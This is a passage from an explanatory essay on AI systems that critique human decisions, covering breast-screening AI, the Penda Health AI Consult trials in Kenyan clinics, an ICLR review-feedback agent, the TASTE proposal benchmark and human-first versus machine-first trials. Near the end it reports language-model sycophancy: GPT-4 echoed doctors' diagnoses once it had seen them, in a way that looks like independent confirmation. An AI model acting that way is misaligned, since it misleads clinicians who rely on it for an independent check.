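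Some of that gap exists simply because many of those cancers were not yet visible. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists review the scans of 46 such cancers, knowing where each one later appeared. In 41% of them, the radiologists found nothing that would have justified a recall. Another AI system marked the right place in 10 of the 18 cancers that had left at least a subtle sign. That rate is higher than one third, but 18 cases are too few for a firm comparison.

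The overlap is also far from complete in the other direction. *AI false negatives in breast cancer*, a report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which AI missed 14% of 1,097 cancers. Radiologists judged that 62% of the missed cancers were visible enough to act on. Relying on the AI does the most harm with these cancers, because an attentive reader could have found them.

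### Making silence less misleading

The most direct remedy is for the critic to state what it checked. A prescribing program with no objections could report that it found no allergies or interactions, but did not check the dose against kidney function because the last blood test was two years old. The doctor would then know what to check. General warnings are much less useful. Lyell's students knew that the alerts could be wrong, but had no way of knowing what they could be wrong about. AIDA's warnings about its weaknesses were more specific.

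A list of checks becomes easy to ignore if it is the same for every order, so it should probably mention only gaps that matter to the patient. It also works poorly for software that examines everything and still misses things, such as a mammography system. Such software could report where it is least reliable. The study of 1,097 cancers found that AI was more likely to miss those that were small or in dense tissue, and the person reading the film can see whether a breast is dense. A language model can write "I checked for interactions" without having checked, so the statement is trustworthy only if separate software runs each check and records the result.

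A hospital could also plant faults that the critic does not flag, and tell people afterwards which ones they missed. The critic's real failures are too rare to learn from. If two orders in 1,000 are harmful and unflagged, a doctor who writes 20 orders a day will write a harmful, unflagged order about every 25 days, and may never find out. Planted faults would also let the hospital measure m0 and m1 for its own staff. They belong in a training system, because a planted prescription that reached a real patient could be disastrous.

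However, the evidence on whether this works is discouraging. Lyell and colleagues list exposure to software failures, training about over-reliance and reminders to verify among the remedies that had achieved little by 2017. An editorial on the 2026 eye-tracking study, which Hall quotes, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. These tests would show what the AI misses and when a software update had made it worse, but not how many of the missed cases readers also miss.

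The third remedy is to withhold the critic's output until the person has recorded an answer. Alberdi's experiment shows that asking people to look first is not enough, so the software has to require it. A reader who marks suspicious areas before seeing the AI's result can't skip part of that search because the AI marked nothing there. She may still delete her own mark if the AI did not make one. A screening centre could prevent this by sending every disagreement to another reader.

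In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and there is a further review if they disagree. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* examines replacing one of them with AI. The remaining reader can then work without seeing the AI's output. When the ScreenTrustCAD trial replaced the second radiologist with AI, it found about as many cancers as before, but 38% more cases needed further review, which takes time.

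Even this arrangement can't stop people from relaxing when they expect a later check. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports on an AI screening system with an additional "Safeguard Review". The researchers acknowledged that radiologists' awareness of this review may have influenced how many women they recalled. Without data on missed cancers, the researchers could not tell whether the first readers had become less careful.

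## Language-model critics in Nairobi clinics and in peer review

A prescribing alert can warn about two drugs that interact, but not about a diagnosis that doesn't fit the symptoms or a question the doctor forgot to ask. A language model can read all of a doctor's notes and comment on any part of them. Researchers have run large field tests of such critics in Kenyan clinics and at an AI conference.

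### From a button to a traffic light

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and treats people of every age with almost any complaint. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda came to use a critic for this work.

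In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees into its record software to give reminders about some common conditions. Within a year, with help from other efforts to improve care, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But the reminders covered few of the situations an officer meets in a day, and the clinics still had problems with history taking, diagnosis and treatment.

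In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult, a language-model critic that commented when an officer pressed a button. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none harmful. But officers used AI Consult in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Like the first version of FRAMER, it was a passive critic, so it could not help officers who didn't think to ask.

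The version Penda introduced in January 2025 is active and incremental. Whenever an officer finishes typing in one of five fields (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider:

- Green appears as a tick and means that the model has no concerns.
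- Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red appears as a pop-up, which she has to acknowledge before she can continue.

After acknowledging a red warning, the officer can leave her plan as it was. If she changes it, the model reviews it again. In one case, a red warning helped a clinician notice and remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

Penda had to experiment with the timing of the review. It first ran the review only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Later, a bug made acknowledging one red warning trigger another review, so officers got repeated pop-ups about notes they were still writing.

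The green tick was also added, because without it officers waited in case a warning was coming. It shows that the review has finished, which is often unclear in ordinary prescribing software, but it doesn't mean that the plan is sound.

### Getting officers to act on red warnings

On 30 January 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode", recording its warnings without showing them. Penda could then compare how many visits in each group were "left in red", meaning that the model's last response on at least one part of the visit was red.

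At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the warnings were making little difference. One cause was that the system responded too slowly to be useful when many officers used it at once. Penda reworked the software until responses took less than three seconds on average. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

Penda then coached officers to write during the visit and chose a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool. It also sent each officer her own left-in-red rate and her rank among her peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% among those who could not.

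This complicates the claim that AI Consult leaves decisions to the clinician. Officers didn't have to follow red warnings, but their employer counted how many they left unfollowed. They could also sometimes clear a warning by rewording their notes without changing the treatment. A clinic shouldn't aim for zero unfollowed warnings, since some warnings are wrong. One officer complained of getting a red warning for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medication down.

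### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues report a study of 39,849 visits, although the two groups they compared add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing that the study involved an AI tool. They scored each part of a visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

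The table covers the period from 1 March, after the first month of adjustments. The error rates are approximations calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Error rate without AI Consult | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% (22–41%) | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% (1–19%) | 35% | 31% |
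| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24%) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18%) | 57% | 49% |

By these physicians' standards, about half of the treatment plans still contained an error when the officer had the critic. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than they would have by chance about whether it contained an error. But since the physicians didn't know which officers had the critic, their disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one.

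A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end, officers with AI Consult were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Two other OpenAI models that rated the visits found reductions in treatment errors of 19% and 22%, larger than the physicians had found. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had already been assessing the officers' notes as they wrote them.

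The colours were only a rough guide to quality, so an officer who treats a green tick as approval takes a considerable risk. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red response on treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green. For the choice of tests, the error rates were 29%, 33% and 31%, so the colour did not help an officer judge whether she had ordered the right ones.

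The critic also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 minutes without it.

There was no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' later behavior can also be a misleading measure, since those who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drug they wanted.

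Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about patients who died. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer was in the shadow group and never saw the red warnings. The other was a baby with low oxygen. The model recommended giving oxygen, but this was in the first month, when red warnings did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. In three other cases the model failed to suggest a safer course, including for a woman in early pregnancy who received a drug she should not have had.

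Penda built AI Consult with its software supplier, and staff of Penda and OpenAI evaluated it. OpenAI paid for the study.

### A trial that counted treatment failures

A more independent test followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 Penda clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers in Kenya and at the University of Birmingham led the trial, with funding from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two coauthors hold stock options in Penda.

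The researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which group a patient was in, then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

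The adjustment could reverse the direction of the result because the share of patients seen with the tool varied widely between clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, and another contributed 24 without and 329 with. If failures were more common at clinics like the second, the raw totals would make AI Consult look worse than it was.

The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it was too small to confirm a modest benefit. Detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions or deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

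A trial of this size also provides little evidence about rare conditions. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She credited AI Consult, saying she would have missed the sound on any other day, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Even if AI Consult saved a few such children, the effect would hardly show in a comparison of nearly 10,000 patients, most of whom recover whatever the officer does.

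The notes improved, as in the earlier study. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record when the officer had AI Consult. But officers could copy its suggestions into the record, so the physicians may sometimes have been rating the model's text. The trial found no clear difference in antibiotic use, the treatment of high blood pressure or the diagnosis of malnutrition. Some of those comparisons involved few patients, but none showed that treatment improved as much as the notes did.

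Agweyu and colleagues also had their expert panel review 1,000 red warnings. The panel judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% neutral and 4% to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. That is a better record than many drug-order alerts have, though the standards differ. These ratings don't measure whether the warnings made any difference to patients.

Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their choice was justified only 28% of the time. Unlike in the earlier rollout, officers had no added incentives to comply, so the trial measured the critic's effect with much less pressure from management. Its results may be a better guide to what another chain of clinics would get from installing the software and leaving people to use it.

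### Reviewing the reviewers at ICLR 2025

Peer review is already a form of critiquing. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested a program that comments on the reviews themselves. They ran it at ICLR 2025, a fast-growing AI conference that received 11,603 papers.

Their Review Feedback Agent checks reviews for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answers and unprofessional remarks. It has no access to the reviewer's scores and doesn't suggest new criticisms. The reviewer receives the feedback about an hour after submitting her review, and she can revise the review or ignore the feedback. The paper's authors and the other reviewers can't see the feedback.

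The program makes five calls to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. The first two draft feedback separately, the third merges the drafts, the fourth removes anything inaccurate or petty, and the fifth puts the result in a standard format. Four automatic tests then check that the feedback is constructive, addresses the reviewer, does more than repeat her words, and is correctly formatted. If the feedback fails these tests twice, the reviewer receives none. The tests don't check whether the feedback is accurate, which depends on the fourth call.

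In one exchange, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The program pointed to a table that seemed to give results for Llama 2 and asked whether that answered the question. The reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 and a particular dataset, which made a much more useful answer possible.

Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. This selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 without it. The program found nothing to improve in 2,692 of the selected reviews, and its feedback on another 829 failed the tests, so 18,946 reviews received feedback.

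Of the reviewers who received the feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the comparison group, so the feedback prompted roughly one reviewer in six to make changes they would not otherwise have made. Reviewers used only about 18% of the 69,836 suggestions, according to a count the researchers made with the same Claude model.

Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This is weaker evidence of better reviews than the figure suggests, because the comparison used 100 reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues themselves cite research in which length strongly influenced people's judgments of review quality.

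The measured effects on later discussion are more trustworthy because they come from comparing the randomly chosen groups, but they are small. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5%, or six words, longer. Of the reviewers with feedback, 31.7% changed a score during the discussion, against 30.6% of those without it. Longer exchanges may be more thorough, or they may only take more time.

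The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. This does not necessarily mean the program failed, because it was meant to make criticisms clearer, and a clearer explanation of a serious flaw should not get a paper accepted. A better test would be whether authors fixed more problems in their papers, which the researchers did not measure. The same team built and evaluated the program, in collaboration with the conference.

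### Choosing between research proposals

A critic of research plans eventually has to judge whether a plan is good, because a proposal can be clear, specific and polite and still not be worth a year's work. The ICLR program did not have to make that kind of judgment about papers.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell better proposals from worse ones in AI safety, which is research on how to prevent harm from AI systems. The study started with 93 proposals by people in a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have led to each one, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to a selection of these questions.

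Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them reviewed each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident, but only 49% across all judgments.

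For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the weakest agreed about 41% of the time.

On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A laboratory would be unwise to let any of these models choose its projects, though a score below 50% on so few pairs doesn't necessarily mean that a model tends to choose bad research.

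Two faults explain part of the result. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the proposals. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although their instructions matched the human rubric, which said not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy improved by 17 points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question. That comparison involved only 18 pairs, but it resembles the work of a critic, which must compare plans for the same problem.

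*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for 14 models, which averaged about 51% when choosing between research options. On engineering options, they averaged 58% on one type of question and 36% on another, so the design of such a test can matter more than its subject.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE measures agreement with experts rather than whether the research would have succeeded. The experts may also share fashionable views that a model is right to ignore. A model wrote the proposals, and people's plans might be easier or harder to judge. Anthropic researchers and a fellow in its program built the benchmark and tested both Anthropic's and competitors' models on it, so they had no obvious reason to publish poor scores for Anthropic's models.

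Choosing the better of two proposals also differs from finding a fault in one. A model could fail to see which of two projects matters more and still notice that one has no control group. GPT-4o is much older than the models in TASTE, yet physicians approved of most of its red warnings. Penda had put clinical guidelines into GPT-4o's instructions. Medicine has many such agreed standards, whereas experienced researchers hardly agreed about proposals until they had discussed them. Language models are probably more reliable critics where people have already written down what a good plan looks like.

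### How they compare with rule-based critics

Language models clearly cover more than sets of rules do. Penda's decision trees dealt with some common conditions, while AI Consult reviewed every visit at several points. But nobody can write a complete list of what AI Consult checks, as a hospital can for a set of rules. Its failures on the choice of tests would have been hard to predict from its instructions, and were found only because physicians rated thousands of visits.

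A language model can also invent a fault, and unlike a rule, it may respond differently to the same entries. Some Penda officers mentioned invented claims, and one said that the advice on treatment kept changing.

Preventing a critic from inventing faults can also keep it from raising many real ones. The ICLR team allowed its program to say that a reviewer had misunderstood a paper only if it was certain and could quote the passage that proved it. As a result, the program rarely raised misunderstandings, and the vast majority of its comments asked reviewers to be more specific. Such requests are seldom false, but they are less valuable than catching a reviewer who has misread the main result. Thakkar and colleagues do not report how many of the program's comments were wrong.

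The remaining difference is how a critic responds to the person's view. A rule about kidney function gives the same alert however confidently the doctor explains her dose. A language model reads her explanation, so it can accept a good reason that no designer foresaw, but a bad reason stated confidently might also persuade it. The opposite can happen too, as it did to the officer whose patient couldn't keep medication down.

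Neither field test measured how often the critic accepted a bad argument or rejected a good one. Penda could measure the first by taking treatment plans that physicians agree are wrong and submitting each with no explanation, with a hesitant explanation and with a confident one. If the confident explanation turned more of the red warnings green, the critic would be least reliable for officers who are confident but mistaken, who need it most.

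## Trials of whether the person or the machine should answer first

The case for critiquing systems depends on the assumption that people judge better when they work out their own answer before seeing a machine's than when they start from the machine's answer. The AIDA experiments don't test that assumption directly, because none of the technologists received a complete answer from the program.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating. Inexperienced readers got 80% right when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. A 1994 study of flight planning had already raised the worry that showing people a machine's plan first might mislead them. But all of Dratsch's readers saw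 the suggestion first, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have resisted wrong suggestions better after committing to an answer.

A fair test randomly assigns people to one of two orders and keeps everything else the same, including the machine and the cases. In the human-first order, people record an answer before they see the machine's, while in the machine-first order they see the machine's answer from the start. The test also needs enough cases in which the machine is wrong, because people can't do better than copy a machine that is always right.

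Suppose the machine is wrong in a share w of cases. Answering first raises people's accuracy by g percentage points in those cases and lowers it by l points in the rest. Human-first work is then more accurate overall only if

w × g > (1 − w) × l

So human-first work can protect people from the machine's errors and still leave them less accurate on the whole.

### Radiologists reading X-rays of dogs

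Most early comparisons used members of the public, but *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI system estimated the likelihood of each finding and flagged those it rated at least 60% likely. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, while eight recorded their own answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

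| Outcome | Machine first | Person first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | about 190 seconds | about 190 seconds |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the same image earlier. The clear-cut findings are those on which radiologists seldom disagree.

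On the clear-cut findings, having the person answer first gained four points when the AI was wrong and lost two when it was right. By the formula, this order would help overall only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, but it was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The study was too small to confirm differences of this size, and the four-point gain could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that the flags influenced people. A finding that the AI rated just above 60% is hardly more likely to be real than one rated just below, but only the higher one gets a flag. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output first, the share who reported a finding jumped from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25% to 40%. The flags mostly influenced the reporting of minor findings. When the AI flagged something critical to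 the animal's health, the two groups reported it about equally often.

The radiologists who answered first also rated the AI much lower for speed, although they took no longer than the others. They may have resented going back over work they had finished.

### Choosing ingredients

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a larger effect in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

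Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with an average of 27% for people using the other three designs.

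Across all the meals, however, the figures were 56% and 57%. People must therefore have scored about five points lower with the slower designs when the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this loss nearly cancelled the gain.

The three slower designs did not differ significantly from one another. Answering first may have helped only by making people pause, in which case a delay would work as well. It also left people open to bad advice. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time in the same cases, so if those who answered first did about as well as people using the other slower designs, many of them must have started with the right ingredient and then given it up.

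People also tended to trust and prefer the designs they performed worst with when the AI was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking its users might well pick the most misleading one.

Other experiments with the public have given mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which answering first made people only marginally more accurate and another in which order made no difference. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong support distorted their judgments, particularly when they saw it before making their own.

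### Doctors with a language model

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant randomized trial. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Twenty-seven doctors saw the model's analysis first. The other 43 first answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the model, and then kept or revised their answers.

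The doctors who answered first scored 75% before they saw the model's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The three-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the true difference could plausibly be from about two points in favour of answering first to nearly eight against.

The researchers planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference, which required 225 cases. The number of cases required rises with the square of the precision, so reliably detecting a three-point difference would take about 2,500. The trial therefore shows that order probably doesn't have a huge effect, but not that it is unimportant.

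The machine-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient. The difference was significant, but it was one of several secondary comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely. It is still evidence against the idea that doctors reason better if they commit to an answer first.

Doctors took 631 seconds per case when the machine answered first and 688 when they did, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to a statistically significant 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, but all six came from the group that answered before the machine, so the comparison was no longer fully randomized. Unlike the radiologists, both groups liked the system, and about 95% of each said they would use it in their daily work.

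The trial provides little evidence on whether committing to an answer first protects doctors from a machine's mistakes, because the researchers did not select cases that the model got wrong, and the model did very well by itself. Committing first did not protect them completely, since after seeing the model's analysis they improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but made them worse in 12. The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), describes the results as a source of hypotheses for studies in real clinics.

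### The opposite pattern among endocrinologists

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. Five junior specialists made a diagnosis and then reviewed suggestions from PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature. Three other junior specialists and three residents saw its suggestions from the start.

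Specialists who answered first were about as accurate as those who had PULSE from the start, naming the right disease as their main diagnosis in 48–56% of cases compared with 45–60%. Residents with PULSE did at least as well, although residents working alone were right in less than a quarter of cases.

Surprisingly, the doctors who answered first agreed more with the machine, PULSE. The correlation between their main diagnoses and PULSE's ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for the other doctors. Fogliato and colleagues had found that answering first reduced agreement with the machine.

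The groups were tiny and the paper does not describe assigning doctors to them at random, so the difference may come from the people in them. It could also reflect reasonable behaviour. Junior specialists working alone were right only about a third of the time on these cases, so they had good reason to doubt their own answer when PULSE gave a different one. The radiologists were right about most findings, so they had less reason to doubt theirs. Whether people keep a first answer may depend more on how sure they are of it than on having written it down.

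*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises Liu and colleagues' 2025 synthesis of 52 clinical studies, which favours showing doctors the machine's output earlier. Doctors did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one followed the other. Comparisons between studies are weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because the studies also differ in their machines, tasks and doctors.

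*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested ways of dividing chest X-rays between an AI and a physician. Accuracy was 87% when the AI read each image first and passed the ones it was unsure about to the physician, and 82% when the physician read first and passed uncertain ones to the AI. Only one of them made the decision for most images, so the study doesn't show how advice affects a person's judgment.

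### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two groups can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Suppose investigators are deciding whether suspects match the evidence, and half of the suspects do. One group identifies 70% of the true matches and wrongly accuses 20% of the other suspects. Another identifies 80% and wrongly accuses 30%. Both groups are right 75% of the time, but the second accuses 50% more innocent people.

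Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell cases apart from the amount of evidence someone requires before answering yes. It measures that requirement, called the criterion, as

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of true matches that people identify, F is the share of non-matches that they wrongly accept, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that people accept weaker evidence. In the example, c is 0.16 for the first group and −0.16 for the second, although both groups tell the cases apart equally well.

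Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used this measure in an experiment with 290 people. (This is Tim Miller, not the designer of ATTENDING.) Participants looked at 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ between the designs. Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34, about the size of the shift in the example. When the AI helped people explore the evidence without recommending an answer, their criterion stayed close to that of people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people given a plain recommendation.

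The experiment varied whether people saw a recommendation, not when they saw it. But it shows that trials that vary the order could miss an effect if they report only overall accuracy. A lower criterion can be appropriate, as in a screening test where a missed cancer matters more than a false alarm.

The results of these trials also depend on who judges the work and what they give credit for. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) describes an experiment on when creative teams should get access to AI. Giving even a little credit for a wide range of ideas reversed the conclusion about late access. Scores from a large panel of language models showed the benefit of having AI, but not the effect of its timing. Researchers who use models to grade trials of who should answer first could therefore miss a difference that human graders would find.

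### When commitment blocks a correction

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's later judgment to be pulled towards the first answer she considers. Answering before the machine does protects her from anchoring on its answer, but she can anchor on her own instead. The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's. They changed about 5% of the judgments the AI disagreed with.

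Some of this was sensible, since only 52% of the AI's flags were correct. But only 39% of the findings these radiologists reported were correct, so they would have gained by taking the disagreements more seriously. Fogliato and colleagues mention research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when reversing it led to better results. Another possible explanation is that checking 33 findings a second time is tedious.

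Other specialists give more weight to the machine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In their final estimates, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own independent estimate and 0.44 to the AI's, so a pathologist who had thought 40% and saw the AI suggest 60% would settle on about 48%. Their estimates moved towards the AI's whether that made them better or worse.

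*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* illustrates a benefit and a drawback of having doctors commit to an answer first. Doctors with a model's help included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of kidney cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without it. The assisted doctors rarely dropped a correct first answer after seeing the model's, but they scored well below the model alone, so they must also have passed over a lot of good advice.

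A possible solution is to collect both answers independently, without asking the same person to reconcile them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests such an arrangement, in which a human approves the final choice but the AI doesn't influence anyone's judgment. This arrangement was more accurate than giving people AI advice, except when the people did no better than chance. Advice did worse because people were poor at telling good advice from bad and used too little advice overall. But collecting independent answers takes more staff time, as the extra reviews did in breast screening.

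### A machine that has read the person's answer

A language model may also be influenced by what the person writes. Everett's team instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, which were in the same message. The researchers then compared 29 cases from each group. The model's list of diagnoses included all three of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it had only the case.

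The model listed five diagnoses, so in nearly half of the human-first cases it could add only two that the doctor had not already thought of. Such a list is a poor second opinion, but it looks like independent confirmation. This overlap may also partly explain why the machine-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. If so, the problem was less asking doctors to answer first than showing their answers to the model too early.

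This tendency to agree is called sycophancy. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns of a loop in which a clinician's mistaken diagnosis steers the model, and the model's confident reply reassures the clinician. People may notice sycophancy and still trust the advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person. Participants rated the chatbots as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also as more trustworthy and convincing. Donations did not differ between the two kinds of adviser.

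An obvious remedy is to send the model the case alone, save its answer, and only then show it the doctor's. ONCOCIN worked this way in 1983, calculating its own treatment before comparing it with the doctor's. Separating the steps in software should work better than an instruction in the prompt, which GPT-4 did not reliably follow. But this protects only the first answer, and the model could still abandon that answer when it comments on the doctor's reasoning.

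### A later answer is not a critique

In most of these experiments, people who answered first saw the machine's answer later. The radiologists saw the same likelihoods and flags as their colleagues, with no comment on what they had reported. A critique would have addressed their reasons, for example by pointing to the part of the image that counted against a finding. Advice that would have been the same whatever the person answered is easier to dismiss. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, note that clinicians may pay attention to such advice in an experiment but find it superfluous in real work if it appears after they have entered an order.

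Everett's system came closest to a critique. It produced a table that compared the doctor's diagnoses with the model's and commented on each. The table was part of the procedure for the human-first group, though it failed to appear in 10% of their cases, and was optional for the machine-first group. The two groups therefore differed in the order of answering, the information the model received and the use of the table, so the trial can't separate the effects of these differences.

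A better trial would randomly assign doctors to three groups, all using the same model. The first would see the model's answer before giving their own, the second would answer and then see the model's answer, and the third would answer and then read the model's critique of their reasoning. The model would have to analyse each case before reading the doctor's answer, and the cases would include some it was known to get wrong. If the third group did better than the second, the benefit would come from the critique and not just from answering first.

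### How far the blood-bank result generalizes

In the AIDA pilot, technologists made fewer errors with a critic than with a program that did parts of the work for them. The trials don't contradict that result, because none of them let people delegate part of the work, but they give little support for generalizing it into a rule that people should answer first. When the machine was wrong, answering first often helped people, but usually not enough to raise overall accuracy. Among doctors using a language model, the best evidence slightly favors the machine answering first.

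AIDA also avoided both problems that weakened human-first work in the trials. It commented on each wrong mark immediately, when the technologist was not yet strongly committed to the mistake. Its rules did not depend on her opinion, so its comments could not shift towards her view.

The blood-bank result therefore probably applies best to work that people do in small, visible steps that a critic can check against the evidence, such as calculating a drug dose or auditing accounts. It applies less well to reading an X-ray, where much of the judgment happens at a glance and a critic can examine only the conclusion.

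## The Transfusion Medicine Tutor and colonoscopy: does a critic build or erode skill?

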